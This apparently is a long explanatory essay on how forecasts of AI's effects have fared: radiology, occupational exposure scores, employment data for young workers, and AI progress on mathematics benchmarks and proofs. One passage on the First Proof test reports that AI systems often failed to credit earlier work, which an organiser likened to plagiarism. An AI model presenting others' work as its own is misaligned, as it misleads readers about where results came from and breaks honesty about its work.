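Most approved AI tools answer one question about one type of scan, such as whether a chest scan shows a lung nodule. A radiologist would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day, and the output would be a list of separate answers. False alarms would also add up. If 50 programs read each scan, each with a specificity of 98.5%, as in MASAI, and made their mistakes independently, about 53% of healthy patients would get at least one false alarm (1 − 0.985⁵⁰).

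This obstacle is shrinking. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) notes that the field still focuses heavily on chest X-rays and on models for a single type of scan, but some newer systems draft a whole report. By late October 2026, Mosaic's models had drafted nearly 8 million reports under a research protocol, according to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*. A radiologist reviews each draft.

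Programs often do worse on patients and scanners that weren't in their training data, so a hospital can't assume that a published accuracy figure will hold for its own patients. SimonMed (2026), a chain of American imaging centres, tested a model trained on more than 5 million chest X-rays. The model found 62.6% of lung nodules in SimonMed's patients, and 80.8% after further training on 150,000 of the company's own examinations. The extra training also made it slightly more likely to flag healthy patients, so part of the gain may come from flagging more X-rays overall.

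René Vidal, an engineering and radiology professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Eadicicco that developing, testing and approving a medical AI tool could take around eight years. On that schedule, a tool started on the day of Hinton's talk would have reached hospitals in about 2024, three years after his first deadline. Mousa adds that a company must seek new approval whenever it retrains a model. Insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because a faulty program could repeat the same mistake on thousands of patients, far more than a careless doctor would harm.

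Even an AI that read images perfectly would replace only part of a radiologist's job. Diagnosis takes about a third of a radiologist's time, according to Mousa. Radiologists spend the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching, and deciding which scan a patient needs. At the Mayo Clinic, Theodora Potretzke used to measure kidneys largely by hand on the screen. An AI tool now does it instantly and saves her 15 to 30 minutes per examination, but she still decides what the result means for the patient.

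Mosaic says that its models raise radiologists' efficiency by about 30%. If that applies only to reading, and reading is a third of the day, the saving is:

⅓ × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3) = 7.7% of the day

In The Penn Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, the radiologist John Mongan says that people who made such predictions "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology". Hinton more or less agrees. He told Big Technology that he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and spent his days interpreting scans.

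### More scans

Hinton now gives another reason for his mistake, which is that demand for health care is elastic, so people buy a good deal more when it gets cheaper. AI makes reading scans faster and cheaper, so hospitals do more of them, which keeps radiologists busy. A member of the radiologists' forum made the same argument in March 2017, suggesting that higher volumes could make AI "a wash for the job market". Another member replied in the same thread that there would be fewer radiologists if volumes did not rise.

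The number of radiologists hospitals need depends on the number of scans and how much of a radiologist's time each one takes. If AI halved reading time and reading was a third of a radiologist's work, each scan would take a sixth less of their time. Hospitals would then need 20% more scans to keep the same number of radiologists busy. If the radiologist accounts for a fifth of the price of a scan, the saving would cut that price by only about 3%, and few markets grow by 20% after such a small price cut.

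Cheaper reading alone is therefore unlikely to explain much of the growth. Waiting lists are a better explanation. Where a shortage of radiologists keeps patients waiting, faster reading lets a hospital scan more of them at the same price. Demand was also growing for reasons unrelated to AI. American hospitals and clinics did about 93 million CT scans in 2023, around 30% more than in 2007, and much of that period came before deep learning. The German study's report, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, notes that guidelines now recommend breast screening for more age groups, which will add to the workload.

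In other occupations too, automating a task need not cut jobs if there is enough unmet demand for the whole service. Hinton thinks call centres have no such unmet demand and predicts, without giving a date, that AI will replace all of their staff.

### Early or wrong?

Hinton began to qualify his forecast within months. By the spring of 2017 he was saying that radiologists would move from work that "a highly trained pigeon" could probably do to more cognitive work. In 2025 he told Lohr that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He has also said his timing was off by about a factor of three, according to dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. Tripling his original five years would move the forecast date to 2031. He still expects AI to do nearly all the image reading eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few very tricky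 cases.

There is a good case that he was wrong only about the timing. AI already matches pairs of radiologists at finding breast cancer, and in about a year general models went from far behind trainees to near experts' raw accuracy. Systems that draft whole reports are removing the problem of narrow coverage, and the millions of drafts that radiologists correct could be used to train better systems. Approval rules and insurance delay adoption, but they can change once the evidence is good enough. The healthy job market up to 2026 is weak evidence about the career of a student who starts training now, finishes in the early 2030s and hopes to work until the 2060s.

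That case is much stronger for reading than for his advice. Even if AI takes over nearly all reading in 2031, a radiologist who began training in 2016 will have had about ten years of well-paid work that patients needed. And "early" is too easy a defence if the date can always move again, as Herbert Simon's did for chess. These measurements, taken at hospitals whose scans the AI has never seen, would help to settle the matter by 2031:

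| Measurement | Result if he was early | Result if he was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone against radiologists on all scans in the order they arrive | AI makes fewer serious errors | AI still needs help with many scans |
| Radiologists' changes to AI drafts | Rarely improve the report | Often correct serious errors |
| Radiologist hours per 1,000 scans | Fall faster than scan numbers rise | Fall slowly, or scan numbers keep pace |

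The second row tests whether the human partner still improves the result, the same test that human-computer chess teams eventually failed. It is also inexpensive to run because companies already store both the draft and the signed report. Independent doctors would have to judge the changes without knowing who made them.

The last row could give a different answer from the other two. By 2031, AI might read nearly every scan while growing demand and other duties keep as many radiologists employed as today. Hinton would then have been right about AI reading scans, though too early, but wrong about the job. When Big Technology asked him in June 2026 whether there would be more or fewer radiologists, he said he didn't know for sure.

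## Job forecasts built from tasks and game results

Hinton reasoned from one task, reading images, to one occupation. Other researchers have tried to do the same for every occupation, using O*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor lists each occupation's tasks and rates how much the occupation needs abilities such as manual dexterity or deductive reasoning. The researchers judge how well machines can handle these tasks and abilities, then combine their judgements into a score for each occupation. Newspapers and politicians have often quoted the results as forecasts of unemployment, although the people who calculated them mostly said they were not.

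### How 70 labels became 47% of employment

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated how many American jobs computers and robots could take over. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled by hand the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They read each occupation's O*NET description and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could perform the tasks, given enough data. An occupation got a 1 if they thought machines could do all of it and a 0 otherwise.

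They then picked nine O*NET ratings for things they expected machines to find hard. Three concern perception and handling (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces), two concern creativity (originality and fine arts), and four concern dealing with people (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others). A statistical classifier learned how these ratings went with the 70 labels and gave each of 702 occupations a probability:

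P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

P is the probability that machines can do the whole occupation, e is about 2.718, and f is a number that the classifier estimates from the nine ratings. An f of 0 gives 50%, and an f of 2 gives 88%. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 70%. Those occupations employed 47% of American workers. Another 19% worked in occupations with a probability between 30% and 70%, and 33% in occupations below 30%.

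To test the classifier, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled 1 and one labelled 0, the classifier put them in the right order about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, not that they were correct. If the group in Oxford shared a mistaken idea of what machines find hard, the classifier learned that mistake and applied it to the other 632 occupations.

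The hand labels were useful because O*NET ratings alone can give implausible results. When earlier researchers used only those ratings to rank jobs by how easily firms could move them abroad, lawyers and judges came out among the easiest to move and telephone operators among the hardest.

The 47% is the share of workers whose occupations score above a chosen line, so it is not even the share of jobs that the model expects machines to be able to do. If the probabilities are taken at face value, that share must lie between these limits:

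Lowest: 0.47 × 0.7 + 0.19 × 0.3 + 0.33 × 0 = 39%

Highest: 0.47 × 1 + 0.19 × 0.7 + 0.33 × 0.3 = 70%

Frey and Osborne said they were not estimating how many jobs machines would actually replace, which would depend on wages, equipment prices, regulation and public resistance. They expected the high-risk jobs to become automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which puts the deadline anywhere from 2023 to 2033. And as with the "feasible" tasks in the 2016 survey, people might still be doing a job in 2033 that machines could have done. The vague deadline and this ambiguity make it impossible to calculate a Brier score for the forecast.

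Frey and Osborne's reasoning is easier to check than their number. They expected legal writing and truck driving to be automated soon, and a first wave of automation to reach most transport, office and factory workers. Progress would then slow while engineers worked on machines' perception and handling of irregular objects, and a later wave would reach jobs that need creativity or social skill. They gave mathematicians as an example of workers protected by their creativity. By 2026 AI systems were proving research theorems, while people still drove nearly all trucks. They also found that the risk fell steeply as wages and education rose, and concluded that automation would mainly hit low-skilled, low-paid work. Most later scores show the opposite pattern, although they also rank bank tellers and bookkeeping clerks high.

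### The same expert labels, but 9%

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in a 2016 report for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that people with the same job title often do different things. According to Felten, Raj and Seamans (2017), in *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*, Arntz and her colleagues applied Frey and Osborne's classification to a survey in which workers had described their own tasks and skills. They put only 9% of jobs at high risk, both in the United States and across the 21 countries they studied. The share ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

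The figure can fall this far without any change in what machines are expected to do. Suppose ten bookkeepers work in an occupation with a 72% probability of automation. Frey and Osborne's method puts all ten above the 70% line. Now suppose four of them only enter figures and have a probability of 90%, while the other six also advise clients and have a probability of 60%. The average is still 72%, but only four are above the line.

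The reply is persuasive about tasks within an occupation. Radiologists, for example, do much more than the task that AI learned. But the 9% estimate is based on the same expert opinions as the 47% estimate, and neither measures what happened to employment afterwards.

### From games to occupations

Edward Felten, a computer scientist, and the business researchers Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started from AI instead of from jobs. For their 2017 draft, which they published in short form as *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (2018), they used records kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The group tracked AI results in sixteen categories, two of which were games. From these records Felten and colleagues calculated how fast the error rate had fallen in each category:

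| Category | Rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Real-time video games | 0.271 |
| Image recognition | 0.230 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.189 |
| Speech recognition | 0.081 |
| Abstract strategy games, such as chess and Go | 0.018 |
| Language modelling | 0.013 |
| Translation | 0.009 |
| Writing programs from a specification | 0 |

Video games account for about a quarter of the measured progress. Strategy games account for very little of it, although the draft appeared seven months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. Programming is rated zero because the records contained little or no information about it. Anyone who extended these rates into the 2020s would have expected little from the language models that soon wrote essays and code.

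Felten and colleagues then linked the categories to 52 abilities in O*NET, using their own best estimates and the opinions of several computer science doctoral students. They called this first set of links rudimentary. They also weighted each ability by how much an occupation needs it.

The better-known version came four years later. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, dropped the rates of progress and counted ten AI applications equally, including both kinds of game. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged how closely each application was related to each ability. The exposure of an ability is the sum of its ten ratings:

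Aⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢⱼ

Here i is an AI application, j is an ability, xᵢⱼ is how closely the two are related on a scale from 0 to 1, and Aⱼ is the ability's total exposure. The sign Σᵢ means "add up over all the applications". The exposure of an occupation is a weighted average over its abilities:

Eₖ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) ÷ Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

In this formula, Eₖ is the exposure of occupation k, Lⱼₖ is the level of ability j that the occupation requires, and Iⱼₖ is how important that ability is to the occupation. Felten and colleagues divided each of these last two ratings by its maximum so that neither can exceed 1. They then rescaled the exposure scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

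Take two abilities, reasoning and dexterity, and two occupations, a planner and a surgeon. To keep the sums short, suppose there are only two applications. All the numbers are invented:

| | Reasoning | Dexterity |
|---|---|---|
| Related to strategy games | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Related to language modelling | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Exposure of the ability (A)** | **1.2** | **0.2** |
| Planner (L × I) | 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
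| Surgeon (L × I) | 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 |

Planner: (1.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 1.00

Surgeon: (1.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.70

The surgeon needs as much reasoning as the planner but scores lower, because the division spreads the exposure over a job that also depends on manual skill. In the real data, the division moves surgeons from the third-highest exposure of all occupations to 387th, close to the middle, and physicists from fourth to 61st.

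### What better game-playing does to the score

A new champion program has no effect on the 2021 scores, because the formula contains no term for how good AI is at anything. To see the effect of progress, each application needs a weight, as in the 2017 version. Suppose strategy games now count double because programs have suddenly improved at them. The exposure of reasoning rises from 1.2 to 2 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.0, and that of dexterity from 0.2 to 0.3:

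Planner: (2.0 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ÷ 1.0 = 1.66

Surgeon: (2.0 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8) ÷ 1.6 = 1.15

The planner's exposure has gone up by two-thirds, yet nobody has asked the program to plan anything.

Felten and colleagues ran this kind of simulation in 2017, using a jump in AI performance at real-time video games. The most affected occupations were airline pilots, surgeons, commercial pilots, dentists and firefighters. Telemarketers were the least affected, and proofreaders and telephone operators were also near the bottom. Frey and Osborne had put telemarketers in their high-risk group and used surgeons as an example of a low probability of automation, so the two methods gave nearly opposite rankings.

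The link from game to job holds only under several conditions. The program must win by using an ability similar to the worker's. A person needs fast reactions and spatial awareness both to play a video game and to fly a plane, but a program may win the game through precise timing and millions of practice rounds, which do not help with an engine failure in fog. The ability must also carry over from the bounded task to one where information is missing and errors have serious consequences. Finally, the people rating the links must have judged both points correctly, which is difficult for workers on Mechanical Turk.

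Another problem is that the formula adds abilities together, so strong reasoning makes up for weak dexterity. In surgery, a machine that can decide where to cut but can't hold a scalpel still needs a surgeon. A high score may therefore mean that AI will help with part of the job. Felten and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't distinguish between AI that replaces workers and AI that makes them more useful. Human-computer chess teams suggest that AI that helps workers can come to replace them as programs improve.

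The games hardly affect the 2021 ranking. Felten and colleagues tried leaving out various applications and got similar scores, because people judge nearly every application to be most closely related to thinking. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries rank highest, with accountants at the 99th percentile, and dancers, fitness trainers and roofers rank lowest. The ranking is stable mainly because it measures how much of a job is mental work, which someone could have ranked without knowing anything about AI.

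### Early tests against wages and employment

Felten and colleagues first compared their 2017 score with the government's plans to rewrite official occupation descriptions. The government planned rewrites slightly more often for the occupations rated most affected, but the correlation was 0.07, so the score explained about half of one percent of the variation. The score had no significant correlation with changes in employment between 2010 and 2016. It had a negative correlation with wages (−0.17), which they thought might mean that AI was holding pay down.

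Two years later, in *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2019) used a revised measure that again included strategy games. They found a small rise in wages in affected occupations, whereas the earlier result was a fall. The rise came mainly from occupations that require more software skills. They again found no change in employment on average, though among high-income occupations the more affected ones had gained both jobs and pay.

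A score that takes no position on whether AI helps or replaces workers can't be wrong about employment, since gains in some occupations could cancel losses in others. But for the same reason, a worker in 2010 couldn't have used it to decide whether to change career. Few firms used much AI at the time, so the years after ChatGPT provide a better test.

### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure, mainly using the language model GPT-4's ratings of how far such models could take over each O*NET task.

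They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Had the exposed jobs kept pace, employment in them would be at 1.10 times its old level instead of 0.89:

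1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 19%

The shortfall has grown from 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of those they already had, and base pay hardly changed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude, which separate requests that hand over a task from requests for help with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over, but not where they mostly asked for help. This is the best evidence in the study that AI is involved in the decline, since a general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously produce this difference.

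Critics have offered other explanations, and Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25, after various adjustments:

| Adjusted for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
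| Nothing | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates explain very little of the gap, although the measure of sensitivity to them predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Adjusting for education cuts the gap by half or more, and with all three adjustments neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. Exposed jobs tend to need degrees, so a separate problem in the graduate job market, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, could produce the same pattern. But AI may also be good at exactly what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. We can't tell from these data which explanation is right.

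There are two other reasons for caution. Young people's employment in exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic, and 13 of the 30 points their relative position has lost since mid-2020 only reversed that boom. The gap is also much smaller outside ADP's clients, which are larger than the average firm. In the government's American Community Survey, the difference from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 points, with a plausible range that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data.

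In the summary of the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also say that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring, the kind that supplied the headline figure in earlier versions, have become more sensitive to technical choices. The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

With the exposure scores from Felten and colleagues and other alternative measures, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations also fell, by 10 to 13%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most such scores rank office work highest. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, also used the Felten score, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues list their study among those that found no widespread decline in exposed jobs.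 Exposure may therefore have helped to predict where beginners would struggle, but would have been a poor guide for people in their forties, whose employment in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

### Canada and France

Statistics Canada used a national survey of workers aged 15 to 64 that goes back to 2006, and looked at how often people start and leave jobs. Its study appeared in the autumn of 2026. According to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, hiring rates for people aged 15 to 29 changed as follows between the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026:

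| Jobs | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low exposure to AI | 4.0% | 3.3% | 18% |
| More open to replacement by AI | 3.2% | 3.0% | 6% |

If AI were the main cause, the second row should show the larger fall. Hiring in jobs with a lot of coding dropped from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021. The study's co-author Tahsin Mehdi suspects that firms had hired too many people, and he also mentions American tariffs and rapid population growth. In an earlier study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette found that employment had generally grown up to December 2025 regardless of exposure to AI, and noted that some of the trends began before AI tools were widely available.

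The Canadian result is a reason to doubt that AI has had a large effect on young workers everywhere, but it doesn't refute the American result. A group aged 15 to 29 includes students with summer jobs, who could hide a problem among new graduates, and a survey covers far fewer people in each occupation than a payroll company's records do.

There is less evidence from France. INSEE (2026), the national statistics office, reports that employment has turned down over the past two years in the most exposed sectors of both France and the United States. The decline is clearest in computer programming, where output is still growing, which suggests higher productivity more than weak demand. For the Banque de France, Genre and Parpais describe a survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mostly in support functions, and firms expected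 it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. This forecast comes from employers themselves and can be checked in 2029. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that nobody can yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of AI.

### Forecasts with dates

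Exposure scores describe jobs as they are now. For predictions of employment that someone can later check, one has to look elsewhere. On Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, members of the public and five forecasters with strong records predict how American employment will differ from its 2025 level. Metaculus compares their forecasts with projections from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which expects growth of about 3% over a decade without allowing for a large effect from AI. Spread evenly over the years, that gives a simple standard to beat:

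| Year | Metaculus median | Official projection, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | +1% | +0.6% |
| 2030 | −0.5% | +1.5% |
| 2035 | −4% | +3% |

The 2027 result should be known by early 2028, but the two forecasts for that year are too close together for it to show much about AI. The 2030 result, due by early 2031, will be a better test. The official projection will have been closer if employment in 2030 is more than 0.5% above its 2025 level, and the forecasters will have been closer if it is below that. A recession could cause the lower figure even if AI had no effect. Metaculus therefore also asks what would happen if the economy kept growing and, separately, if AI stopped improving. The difference between the main forecast and the one in which AI stops improving would show how much of the expected decline the forecasters attribute to further progress in AI.

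The median also hides disagreement. In the first round, the median for 2035 was about −3%, but a Metaculus post about that round quotes Ľuboš Saloky, one of the five experienced forecasters, who expected a fall of roughly 11%. Another of the five, Patrick Molgaard, pointed out that employment in photographic processing took five years to halve after 2010, though digital cameras had already made the work obsolete.

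That post also reports that the "most AI-exposed" occupations will shrink by 17.2% by 2035 while the least exposed grow by 4.6%. But according to the hub's explanation, these groups are the three kinds of occupation with the worst forecasts and the three with the best, so there would be a gap between them even if exposure to AI were unrelated to the forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's economists expected labour force participation to stay near its past trend. This doesn't directly contradict Metaculus, because a person who loses a job and looks for another is still in the labour force. Official figures for 2030 will be available in early 2031. The economists also forecast a large fall by 2050 if AI follows the institute's fastest scenario. That forecast can be scored only if the scenario happens, and even then no official statistic will show how much of the fall AI caused.

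Forecasts for single occupations may tell us more. Metaculus will check them against the Bureau's yearly count of jobs by occupation, which normally comes out the following spring, so the last results should arrive in 2036. The forecasters expect only a mild decline in teaching jobs, despite teachers' high exposure scores, because parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. They expect robots to replace more warehouse workers by 2035, even though those workers have low scores. A ranking of future job losses based on exposure scores would put teachers above warehouse workers.

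## Mathematics: from competition problems to research

Frey and Osborne, like others, thought mathematicians were safe from automation. Most people who predicted dates for AI's progress in mathematics expected it to take much longer than it did.

In 2021 a team at Berkeley published MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school competitions, each with a short answer that a computer can mark. The best language model got about 7% right. A doctoral student in computer science who didn't much like mathematics got 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist got 90%. That August Jacob Steinhardt, a member of the team, set up a forecasting contest with cash prizes. The combined forecast for the best AI score was about 13% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by mid-2025. At the end of June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages.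 It scored 50.3%, close to what the forecasters had expected three years later.

Later in 2021, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, looked for a question on which their different views of AI progress would lead them to different forecasts. They chose whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Olympiad is a contest for school students, who get nine hours over two days to write full proofs for six problems. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold*. The Olympiad's own markers gave a Google DeepMind system the same score.

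The two forecasts, 8% and 16%, have Brier scores of 0.85 and 0.71, so both men would have scored better by saying 50%. The result still favours Yudkowsky, who gave it at least twice the probability. Someone who had found both views equally credible should now give Yudkowsky's a weight of at least two-thirds, which is not enough to settle the argument.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute collected a much larger set of forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, answered 172 questions. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast near-term events well hold particular views about long-term risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had an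 outcome, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on those questions.

Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests. A summary, Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
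| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts look clearly better here, but they and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate across the 38 questions. One reason is that specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had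 forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

Individual participants, expert or not, failed to beat two mechanical rules, predicting "no change" and extrapolating the trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly better than "no change", but they did not beat trend extrapolation. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse than the participants, scoring at about the level of the bottom 3%.

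The institute explains that the mechanical rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But a rule that does well on average can still fail completely on the question someone cares about most. The "no change" rule gives an Olympiad gold medal a probability of 0, so it gets the worst possible Brier score of 1, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts.

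Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so asking the best short-run forecasters can't settle the argument about long-run danger. The test was weak, though, because only a few of the questions were about AI and three years is a short time. A larger group of questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

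### Why the forecasts were too slow

Old information is part of the explanation. The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT appeared, and its forecasts then stood unchanged for almost three years. But prediction market traders, who could update their forecasts every day, still put the chance of Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 below 20%, under slightly stricter rules. DeepMind's systems had already come within one point of gold at the 2024 Olympiad, although they spent up to three days on some problems.

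The participants also gave recent progress too little weight. By the summer of 2022, the best score on MATH had risen from 7% to 50% in about fifteen months. At half that pace, it would have passed 90% by the end of 2024. Steinhardt's forecasters, a year earlier, are easier to excuse because the test was new and they had hardly any trend to extend.

Others misjudged what made proofs hard for a machine. In June 2025 the leading mathematician Terence Tao said that Olympiad problems were too difficult for AI to solve in real time. He argued that a model would need to practise on long proofs, and that "you can't hire enough humans to grade those". The Decoder suggests that OpenAI found a more general training method that didn't need expert feedback on each step. David Levy's forecast for Go had also failed because he assumed that progress required a step that programmers managed to avoid.

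### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched FrontierMath in November 2024 because few existing tests were still difficult for models. It has hundreds of original problems that typically take a specialist hours and sometimes days. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. In July 2025 the group added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number, and a computer checks the answer. The model doesn't have to prove its answer, so even the hardest problems are still bounded tasks.

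| Date | Best model on Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

The last score amounts to 40 of the 41 problems Epoch AI then kept private. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also solved the one problem no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

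Even a trend line drawn in March would have been too low. A straight line from July 2025 gives 63% for September. Test scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, which one can draw by assuming that the odds (the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved) grow by a constant factor:

Odds in July 2025 = 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053

Odds in March 2026 = 0.38 ÷ 0.62 = 0.61, or 1.36 times higher each month

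Odds in September 2026 = 0.61 × 1.36⁶ = 3.9, or a score of about 80%

Some of the remaining gap comes from errors in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a new version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI corrected twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven. The earlier scores probably understated what models could do, because a right answer to a faulty problem can be marked wrong. Forecasters had badly underestimated the error rate. On the Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved "no", one listed reason for doubt was an error rate of "probably 10%".

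OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see most of its problems, but the Tier 4 results don't suggest that its models trained on them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of those Epoch AI had held back, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

The LEAP panel made its forecasts in the summer of 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected a score of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts thought that models would reach 90% on the three easier tiers by 2030. Little more than a year after the panel made its forecasts, a model had nearly finished the hardest tier.

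### From answers to proofs

A correct numerical answer doesn't show that a model can write a proof. For First Proof, a team of mathematicians collected problems that had come up in their colleagues' research. The contributors had already found short proofs but had never published them, so a model couldn't have read the solutions. After a pilot in February 2026, the team tested four AI systems on ten new problems in June. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* describes how thirty experts met at Harvard to grade the answers. A proof passed if a journal would accept it with no more than minor revisions.

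Between them, the AI systems passed seven of the ten problems, though some verdicts were close. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five right by itself. A system from Zurich and Aarhus used the same model but let it consult other companies' models when it was stuck, and got six or seven. Some wrong answers cost almost $1,000 to produce. The systems also failed to credit earlier work so often that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said that in a human "one might call it plagiarism".

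First Proof comes much closer to research than FrontierMath, but its problems were still chosen from ones known to have short proofs, whereas an open problem may have no proof that anyone could find.

### The proofs of 2026

AI systems began to settle famous open problems in May 2026, decades before the date researchers forecast in 2016 for publishable theorems. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. An OpenAI model found a better one, which gains about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics.

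In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on problems from sphere packing to group theory. The blogger Zvi writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the computing needed to find the solutions cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices.

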